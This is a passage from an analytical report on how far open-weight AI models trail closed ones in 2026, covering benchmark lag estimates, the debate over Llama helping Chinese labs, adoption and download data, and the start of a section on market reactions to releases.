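In the 17-benchmark study, open models in 2026 were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability alone. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from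 simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests matters most. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it to be about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On the results DeepSeek had chosen to publish, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI ran nine benchmarks, having committed itself to the selection before it saw the results. Six of them show the problem (scores in percent):

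| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Fixing faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

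On the first three tests DeepSeek's model was close to Opus 4.6, which was less than three months older. On the last three it was far behind. CAISI combined all nine results with a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

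CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond, so the company had not misreported that result. SPAR (2026) compared 194 scores that developers reported with independent results for the same models. The developers' figures were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies, so inflated scores don't seem to favour one side. Developers can improve a model's apparent performance more by choosing what to test than by inflating its scores.

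PortBench is private and ARC-AGI-2 is partly private, which is consistent with the larger gap on private tests in the 17-benchmark study. The usual explanation is that developers of open models train harder for public benchmarks or do less to remove the questions from their training data. If so, public tests understate the gap. But the hacking challenges are public, and DeepSeek's model did badly on those too. The tests with the widest gaps also have the most room for improvement, while every strong model scores above 90 percent on school mathematics.

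Private tests may also overstate the gap. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI had access to some of the private FrontierMath problems, which could have raised its models' scores. Evaluators also test more closed models than open ones on some benchmarks, so a lucky result is more likely to come from a closed model.

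Estimates also differ because researchers define catching up differently. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also measured the gap from the release of o1-preview, but they counted until May 2025, when an updated R1 matched o1-preview's combined score on a set of reasoning benchmarks. This gave a gap of 8.5 months, compared with 4.3 months when using individual score levels. The original R1 had passed some of those levels but was not as good overall.

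Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new one. The latest era began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 caught up in 4.8 months. But they also report that open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which was stronger than Opus 4.5 on their tests. By that measure, the gap shrank by only about 30% from the previous era's 8.5 months. With only three eras, the trend depends heavily on which model is used as the starting point for each.

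CAISI's estimates seem to show the gap narrowing as well. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated that model as similar to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Two months before that assessment, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind. The reported results for GLM-5.2 did not include ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's worst tests, so part of the improvement may come from the change of tests. On hacking, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Opus 4.6, as AISI had on its separate tasks.

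### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these estimates count from a model's release, although its developer may have had it for months by then. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not make a comparable one, Fable 5, generally available until June. A Chinese company that matched Fable 5 four months after its release would be more than seven months behind what Anthropic had in-house.

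Chinese companies also hold models back before release, so only the difference between Chinese and American delays distorts the measured gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a July 2026 essay, suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add about a month. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that longer delays explain the recent narrowing of the gap. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training, while Anthropic took perhaps 114 days to get from Mythos to Fable 5.

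Unreleased models are the right comparison for judging who is ahead in research, and released models for judging what a customer or an army can use. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research could be increasing its lead while the gap between released models stays the same.

### Kimi K3 among the closed models of July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), many Americans had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and the new model seemed to contradict them. But Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3's overall performance still trailed that of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

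The index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares models, placed Kimi K3 third, with 57 points, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Its results on individual tests varied far more:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages, rated by human voters | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Office work with private files (AA-Briefcase) | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
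| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | about 39% | close to 90% for the best |
| Steps completed in a simulated network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 for the best |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker likes | 0 of 41 | 20 for the best |

The first two rows are ratings like those used in chess. If the usual chess formula applies, voters would prefer Kimi K3's web page to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. The office-work result shows that open models do not always do worse on private tests. Artificial Analysis keeps that whole benchmark private, so Moonshot could not have trained on its questions.

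The mathematics result, which The Decoder took from Epoch AI's data, supports the opposite conclusion. So do the hacking results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but it completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

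Because Kimi K3's strengths are so uneven, its lag in months depends on how an index weights different tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) measures the lag on two indexes by counting back to the release dates of the closed models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the Epoch index, its preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Coding and agent tasks, at which Kimi K3 excelled, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index.

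The essay also projects that, if the trends in Epoch's index continue, Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That is about twice the backward-looking figure, because Chinese models were improving more slowly than American ones on this index. In Mozilla's trends, open models are improving faster than closed ones, so the two analyses differ on whether the gap is closing.

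Kimi K3 may have been less of a break from the trend than it seemed. The newsletter article *On Kimi K3* points out that the model's preliminary Epoch score falls exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

### Estimates since August 2026

Later estimates show no sign of the gap disappearing. In September, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. That is at the upper end of AISI's July range, though the two groups used different tests.

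The size of the gap also depends on who released a model last. On 1 September, Mozilla found the best open model five points behind on Epoch's index, compared with an average of eight in the spring. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 166 points by late October, and that two other closed models scored higher. If the best open model was still near Kimi K3's score of 155.5, the gap had more than doubled in eight weeks without any change in what open developers could do. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro soon afterwards.

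The most recent estimate, from 3 December 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counted how long open models took to reach earlier closed models' scores. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) had extrapolated the gap to zero on that same date by extending a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index. Doubleword then warned that a single benchmark might not give the whole picture, and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks.

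The best open models of late 2026 were probably three to seven months behind the best released closed models, with the gap in hacking ability nearer the upper end of that range. Estimates of one or two months come from tests that favor the open models, and estimates of eight to ten months, based on private benchmarks, predate Kimi K3.

### Do the dates support the claim about Llama?

If Meta's releases accelerated Chinese developers, Chinese models should have approached Llama's level soon after each release, and their lag behind closed American models should have shrunk. The effect should have been strongest while Llama was the best open-weight model, and weaker after Chinese models overtook it.

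In the 17-benchmark study, Chinese open models trailed the best open models before July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. After that, the gap between open and closed models is almost the same whether one counts only Chinese open models or all open models. Over roughly the same period, the Chinese lag behind closed American models fell from 14 months (the time taken to surpass GPT-4) to 4.3 months (the time between o1-preview and R1).

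The order of individual releases fits less well. The table pairs Llama models with Chinese models that equalled or surpassed them on Epoch's index. The first row uses the May 2026 version of the index, and the other rows use the October 2025 version. Scores are therefore comparable within each row, but scores in the first row are not exactly comparable with those in the others.

| Llama model | Score | Chinese model | Score | Chinese release |
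|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights (July 2023) | 113.1 | Yi-34B (November 2023) | 117.4 | 3.5 months after |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion (July 2024) | 125.7 | Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 125.5 | 1.5 months before |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion (July 2024) | 128.1 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 132.3 | 5 months after |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 133.5 | DeepSeek-V3 update (March 2025) | 136.2 | 12 days before |

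Yi is the best example supporting the claim that releasing models accelerates rivals. 01.AI used a design taken from Llama, and within four months of Llama 2's release, Yi scored higher than the largest Llama 2 model, though the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Yi also complicates the account that Chinese models caught up in July 2024, because it was at least as good as Llama 2 well before then.

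Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was as good as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and came out six weeks before it. This is evidence that Llama 3.1 did not contribute much to Chinese developers' progress, since they were catching up before they could have used its weights. Meta had released Llama 3 in April 2024, but that was only seven weeks before Qwen2-72B, hardly enough time for Alibaba to train a large new model using what it learned from Llama 3. Earlier Llama models may still have helped Alibaba.

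A similar difficulty arises with GPT-4, which a Chinese model surpassed on Epoch's index in May 2024. Meta's best model at the time, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, scored 119.3, against about 122 for GPT-4's June 2023 version. The margin of error on Llama 3's score is very wide, but if the ranking is right, a Chinese developer reached GPT-4's level before Meta did. In that case, the developer could have built on Llama but could not have reached that level just by copying it.

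DeepSeek-V3 came out late enough to have benefited from Llama 3.1. But it used DeepSeek's own architecture, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about an eleventh of the compute Meta used for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. R1, which brought the gap between open and closed models to its narrowest, succeeded because of a kind of reasoning that no Llama model could yet do.

The period after Chinese models overtook Llama should be the most revealing part of the test, but the measurements conflict. The 17-benchmark study shows the gap growing after January 2025, as one would expect if Chinese developers had lost a useful source of help. AISI's hacking figures show the gap shrinking between 2025 and mid-2026. Even a growing gap would be weak evidence. If Llama had mainly taught Chinese engineers how to train large models, they would have kept that knowledge, and the claim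 would not predict a slowdown.

Several other causes would produce the same pattern of trailing before mid-2024 and keeping up afterwards. Chinese companies put far more money and computing power into language models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and large projects take a year or more to show results. Their researchers gained experience over the same months. Even without released weights, they could read papers from Google, Meta and others and train on the outputs of closed models. Followers also usually have an easier task because the leaders have already shown what is possible. The July 2026 essay on Kimi K3 lists several of these explanations for the speed of Chinese progress since late 2025, when Llama can have played little part, but it cannot separate their effects either.

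Separating them would require a comparison group, such as Chinese laboratories with the same money and staff but no access to Llama. No such group exists, because anyone could download the weights. Developers in Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere had the same access to Meta's models as Chinese developers, but by early 2026 almost none of them had a model among the best open ones. Access to Llama was therefore not enough to catch up. It may still have helped Chinese laboratories more than others, since they had the chips and engineers to use it.

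## Adoption data and the case for wide diffusion

Defenders of open releases can accept that Llama helped Chinese laboratories and still believe that the United States benefited overall. In their view, a country's position in AI depends more on how many firms, programmers and governments use its models than on how far its best laboratory leads, so wide adoption justifies some help to rivals.

### The argument for diffusion

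Countries get rich from a new technology mainly through the industries that use it rather than the companies that invent it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the United States overtook other powers around 1900 because it spread machine tools and engineering skills across its economy, while Germany's lead in advanced chemicals counted for less. Open weights could spread AI in a similar way, because a hospital or factory can adapt a free model to its own work without sending its records to another company or paying for every request.

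Users abroad also help a model's developer. A programmer who has learned the quirks of one model family and written tools for it has a reason to choose the next model in that family. If enough people do this, the family's file formats and interfaces become the standard, and chipmakers and software companies build for them first. Users also find faults and invent improvements that the developer can use in its next model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that China already benefits from such a loop, in which low prices and open weights attract users, and wide use leads to improvements that attract more.

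Besides forgoing these benefits, American developers who stop releasing weights would lose users to Chinese developers, because people who want a model they can download will take someone else's. If Chinese laboratories would have caught up within a few months anyway, the United States would be giving up a lasting advantage in adoption to delay them only briefly.

This argument works only if users stay long enough for the advantage to last and a good part of the benefit reaches the country that releases the models, not just whoever downloads them.

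### The July 2026 letter

A week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations argued for open weights in a public letter. Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as leading the group. The letter as first published on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says that American leadership depends more on "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector" than on any single frontier model.

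The signatories' main reasons are economic. Firms can use cheap, specialised models for most tasks and save expensive frontier models for the hardest ones. Competition between developers, clouds and chipmakers lowers prices, and customers who hold the weights don't depend on one supplier. The signatories also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find faults in open models. They concede that nobody can recall released weights. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, except where it is unlawful.

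The letter contains no estimate of how much releases help rivals, and it never mentions China. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, nevertheless presented the letter as a warning against driving users to Chinese AI. The closest passage in the letter is about restrictions that push innovation overseas.

This omission weakens the case for American releases in particular. A factory that wants a cheap model under its own control can get one from Alibaba. Good open models lower costs, increase competition and free users from reliance on a single supplier, whoever makes them. These benefits are good reasons for the United States not to ban open models, but weaker reasons for American developers to release their own. Only the benefits of loyalty, standards and outside improvements require the models to be American, and the signatories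 say little about these.

Their comparison with open-source software also has limits. *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, points out that programmers cannot read weights line by line as they can source code. Improvements also return to the developer less easily. Someone who fixes an open-source program can send the fix to its maintainers, who can add it to the next version. Meta could not simply add a stranger's fine-tuned Llama to the next Llama. It could learn from the stranger's work, but competitors such as Alibaba could learn from it too.

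Most of the first signatories sell complements to open models. Nvidia sells chips, and *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend 26 billion dollars over five years on open-weight models, partly to make its hardware the industry standard. Microsoft rents out computing power and, although it is OpenAI's largest shareholder, has reason not to depend on one supplier. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that can't afford to train large models. Both signed, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobby group they set up in 2025. Later signatories include Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which sell access to open models that other companies trained. The signatures are therefore not independent judgments of the arguments, although the arguments may still be right.

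OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed the letter on its first day (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By the next day it had 32 signatories, including OpenAI (Xinhua, 2026, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*), and Google joined over the same weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Microsoft stopped adding names after more than 270, and its list in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon and SpaceX. Signing required little of OpenAI and Google, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything.

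Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its closed-model business. Kai-Fu Lee also pointed out the missing names, according to The Next Web, though as the founder of 01.AI he had his own commercial interest.

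Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access and give customers more control. But he doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. He thought openness hardly mattered to the rivalry with China. He was more worried about a model trained in secret for the Chinese army than about a released one, and he wanted tighter controls on chips and on the distillation of closed models. So in July 2026, neither the signatories nor their best-known critic argued that American open releases were speeding up China's progress.

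### Downloads and derivatives

The most widely quoted evidence of adoption comes from Hugging Face, which counts the downloads of every model it hosts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses these counts to track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Mistral's models were the most popular at first, but Meta's overtook them after it released Llama 3 in April 2024. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads at the end of July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads to the American models' 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million, nearly twice Llama's 476 million.

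In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads. Newspapers and Chinese state media have repeated this figure many times, but other counts give different shares.

| Count | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
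| Longpre and colleagues | New models, data to August 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | The year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |

The shares in the first row are calculated from Lambert and Brand's totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 851,000 models, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduced its country figures. The American share in the last row comes from daily.dev's summary, *China is winning the open source AI race*. China leads in every count, but its lead ranges from 4.5 to 21 percentage points.

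The figures differ partly because many uploads have no clear nationality. Longpre and colleagues attributed 13.9 percent of downloads to individual users. Many of these users compress or adapt models from large developers, so a hobbyist's smaller version of Qwen may not count as Chinese. Journalists have added to the confusion. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙 gave 41 percent as China's share of both monthly and total downloads, but Hugging Face had reported that figure for downloads over one year.

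A bigger problem is how downloads are counted. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a company whose automated tests fetch a model a hundred times a day adds a hundred to the daily count, while a bank that fetches it once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds one. This raises the counts of small models most, because they are cheap to run and convenient for testing. According to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer survey, models with under a billion weights made up 83 percent of all-time downloads among models of known size, and models with over 100 billion made up 1 percent. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai together. Download counts are therefore poor evidence about who uses the most capable models.

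Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later data, so some of the growth since China pulled ahead may be an artefact. Hugging Face and Lambert's Interconnects AI both signed the July letter, although anyone can check Hugging Face's current counts.

Counts of derivative models show the same shift from Llama to Qwen. They are better evidence of loyalty because fine-tuning takes some effort. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 percent by February 2026. Qwen's rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent.

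The total number of derivatives is much less certain. In its spring survey, Hugging Face counted 113,000 in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model that uploaders had tagged Qwen. In August, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) quoted the Qwen team's figure of more than 300,000. In December, *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026) reported just over 170,000. Most of these models probably have few users, since 85.6 percent of all models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The counts also exclude models that companies fine-tune privately.

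### Tokens on OpenRouter

The marketplace OpenRouter counts the tokens its customers process, which measures use more directly. Among the ten most-used open models each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. Llama's share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model made the top ten, though some customers may still have used one.

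Chinese models also gained on closed ones. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that OpenRouter's customers used the top American and Chinese laboratories' models about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, which would put the Chinese share at about 64 percent of the combined total. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by mid-July.

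However, OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually easily, and the figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Tokens also differ greatly in price. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a list price of 4.40 dollars per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5 cost 50 dollars. If all Chinese tokens in June had sold at GLM-5.2's price and all American tokens at Fable 5's, Chinese models' 64 percent share of tokens would have accounted for only 14 percent of spending. Actual prices varied, but the example shows that a large share of tokens can bring in a small share of revenue.

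### Models in scientific papers

Scientific papers provide a check on adoption that automated downloads cannot inflate. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for the names of language models. It then used trained classifiers to separate papers whose researchers had used a model from those that only mentioned one, and to remove statements that ChatGPT had helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

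Papers that use only one model family are the most informative about adoption, because a paper comparing many models will include the popular ones anyway. GPT's share of these papers fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in 2026. Qwen reached 22.0 percent, while Llama peaked at 12.0 percent in 2025 and then fell to 8.6 percent.

Much of Qwen's rise took place in China. Dunivin estimated how likely researchers were to choose each kind of model in 2026, after adjusting for date and field.

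| First or last author | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers with no observed link to China still chose other open models twice as often as Chinese ones. Hugging Face has likewise found that models are typically most popular in the regions where their developers work. But Chinese models were spreading abroad, since these researchers' use of them had risen from 0.3 percent in 2023.

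These estimates have weaknesses. Dunivin could identify an author's country for 82 percent of the papers using closed models but only 66 percent of those using open ones. Papers also appear months after the research, so the 2026 figures partly describe choices made in 2025. And the study can't separate the effects of price, language, performance and access on researchers' choices. Even so, it suggests that download totals exaggerate how far Chinese models have displaced American ones outside China.

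### What other developers took from Chinese releases

By 2025 Chinese laboratories were releasing the strongest open models, so other developers had more to take from them than from Meta. Moonshot borrowed from DeepSeek, a domestic competitor. Its technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's, with the same attention mechanism and number of layers. Moonshot increased the number of specialised sub-networks from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads, which reduced the computation needed to process long documents.

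One of Moonshot's engineers explained on the Chinese forum Zhihu that the team had tested other designs and none had clearly beaten DeepSeek's. Keeping a design that DeepSeek had proved at scale also removed one risk from a run in which Moonshot was trying a new training algorithm. Moonshot's deployment guide says that K2 reuses DeepSeek-V3's model code to avoid redevelopment, so programs that ran DeepSeek's model needed few changes to run K2.

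Moonshot saved little compute on the training run itself. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, compared with 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. Multiplying the two figures for each model shows that K2 took roughly nine tenths as much compute. Yi had likewise needed a full training run despite using Llama's design.

Cursor saved a different part of the work by starting from the weights of Kimi K2.5. In March 2026 a user spotted Kimi's name in the identifier of Composer 2, which Cursor had announced without mentioning Moonshot. Lee Robinson of Cursor then said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind the finished one. On that estimate, Cursor would have needed about a third more compute to train an equivalent base itself. It would also have needed the data, the staff and the failed experiments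 that precede such a run, which Robinson's figure leaves out.

| Developer and model | What it reused | What it saved | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3's architecture | Design work and software | The whole training run |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek-V3's architecture | Design work and software | The whole training run |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5's weights | About a quarter of the compute | Further training for programming |
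| Perplexity, R1 1776 | DeepSeek R1's weights | Nearly all the training | Fine-tuning on topics that China censors |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Kimi K2.5's outputs | Data for the start of fine-tuning | Everything before and after that stage |
| AI Singapore, regional model | Qwen's weights | Training a base model | Fine-tuning for South-East Asian languages |

Mistral's models accounted for over half of new derivatives in late 2023. Two years later, Mistral followed DeepSeek's design, though with fewer and larger sub-networks. Perplexity, an American search company, got a reasoning model without paying for the roughly 2.8 million processor-hours DeepSeek used for V3, or for the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, chose Qwen for its latest model, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter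 open-weight models* (2026).

In the summer survey that 腾讯科技 described, most American open releases with over 100 billion weights in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models. This may overstate American dependence on Chinese models, because many of the releases were compressed or converted copies that AMD and Nvidia had adapted to their own chips, which takes far less work than building a product like Composer 2. American developers also released a few large models of their own, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion weights, and Inkling, with 952 billion.

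Releases help competitors generally, and American companies have benefited in the same ways Chinese ones once did. The releaser can even lose its lead to a company it helped. Kimi K2 beat DeepSeek-V3 in Moonshot's own tests about seven months after V3's release, and Moonshot went on to build the strongest open model of mid-2026.

Open models as a group can help a rival a great deal even if losing any one of them would make little difference. Moonshot's own designs had roughly matched DeepSeek's, so without V3 Moonshot would probably have built a similar model somewhat later. Cursor could have started from GLM, Qwen or DeepSeek instead of Kimi. But if every developer had kept its weights closed, Cursor would have needed to train a base model or rent one from a competitor.

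The borrowing among Chinese laboratories also supports the claim that a country gains from outside improvements. DeepSeek lost ground to Moonshot, but China got a better model. The improvements don't stay in the country, though. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5, and Cursor used them.

### How long adoption lasts

Llama is the best test of whether wide use leads to loyalty, because it led all other model families in downloads in early 2025. Its share then fell on nearly every measure.

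| Share of | Llama's peak | Llama later | Leading Chinese family at the later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, top ten open models | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (January 2026) | DeepSeek, 31.1% |
| New derivatives on Hugging Face | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) | Qwen, 69% |
| Papers using one model family | 12.0% (2025) | 8.6% (2026) | Qwen, 22.0% |
| Papers using several families | 58.7% (2024) | 41.3% (2026) | Qwen, 62.1% |

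Llama declined fastest on OpenRouter, where switching is easiest, and disappeared from the top ten within seven months. Scientists, who often want to compare new results with old ones, left more slowly. Llama's downloads still rose from 324 million to 476 million between September 2025 and March 2026, or about 25 million a month. In May 2026, an 8-billion-weight Llama from 2024 was still the most downloaded model of its size. Many of these downloads probably came from existing products and automated tests that nobody had changed.

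Llama's users therefore stayed with the models they already had but were not loyal to Meta. The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 did not stop the decline. Chinese developers have been no better at keeping users. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 75.6 percent in June 2025 to 31.1 percent in January 2026, and a new model from Xiaomi rose from zero to 27.2 percent in about a month. According to Hugging Face, engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

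Setting a standard did little to protect Meta either. The standard lasted longer than Llama's popularity, because Qwen3's code is so close to Llama's. But it mainly made Llama easier to replace, as in Xu and colleagues' model.

Defenders of diffusion can fairly argue that Llama may have declined because Meta fell behind, not because it released its models. Meta released few models after Llama 4, and users left because better ones were available. An American developer can still win users quickly. By May 2026, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as the next model in its size class.

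If users stay only while a model family is among the best, a developer has to keep releasing models close to the frontier to keep those users, and those releases help rivals most. The advantage from wide use then lasts about as long as the developer's technical lead, although the case for diffusion assumed that the lead mattered less than wide use.

### Who gets the benefit

Adoption also brings the releasing developer little money. According to The Economist, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host, which had paid nothing to train it, charged $0.18, more than a third less. Alibaba is in a better position because it also sells cloud services.

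A national strategy of releasing models can make sense despite low revenue if the country's own firms benefit as users, but cheap models benefit users in every country. When an American company replaces Claude with GLM-5.2 for routine work, it keeps most of the saving and Anthropic loses a sale. Z.ai earns little or nothing if another company hosts the model. If the diffusion argument is right, Chinese releases have made American industry more productive while taking revenue from American laboratories.

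Influence over other countries might justify the expense. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes a contest over whose technology the world will run on and who gains leverage from that dependence. Open weights are attractive abroad partly because they give their developer so little leverage. In 2026 Fable was unavailable worldwide for three weeks after the US government tried to limit it to Americans, and The Economist reported that this led many companies to try open models. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of Qwen this way. China could still withhold future versions, and its government has reportedly considered restricting foreign downloads. Countries that depend on Qwen would then need another model, but switching is possible. AI Singapore built earlier versions of its regional model on Llama and Google's Gemma before it chose Qwen.

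## Share prices and API prices after major releases

When firms switch to a free model, they stop paying for another one, and investors try to predict which companies will lose that revenue. Share prices are therefore evidence of who gains and loses from a release, months before any company reports its sales. API prices show more directly whether model developers have had to charge less.

### How an event study works

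An event study measures how far a share or bond moved around an announcement, compared with how far it would normally have moved. Researchers usually estimate the normal movement from the share's past relationship with the whole market, and then subtract it:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share that usually moves in step with the market falls 5 percent on a day when the market falls 1.5 percent, its abnormal return is −3.5 percent. A share's price depends on the profits investors expect, so an abnormal fall after a competitor's release suggests they now expect lower profits.

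Investors react only to surprises, so an important release may leave share prices unchanged if everyone expected it. Measuring prices over a short period can miss a slow reaction, while measuring over a long one picks up unrelated news. Even without these problems, price changes reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and those expectations can be wrong. They also can't show whether a rival will finish its next model sooner.

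### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) compares the two Chinese releases that moved share prices most. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, reports raw price changes, whereas a full event study would subtract an expected return.

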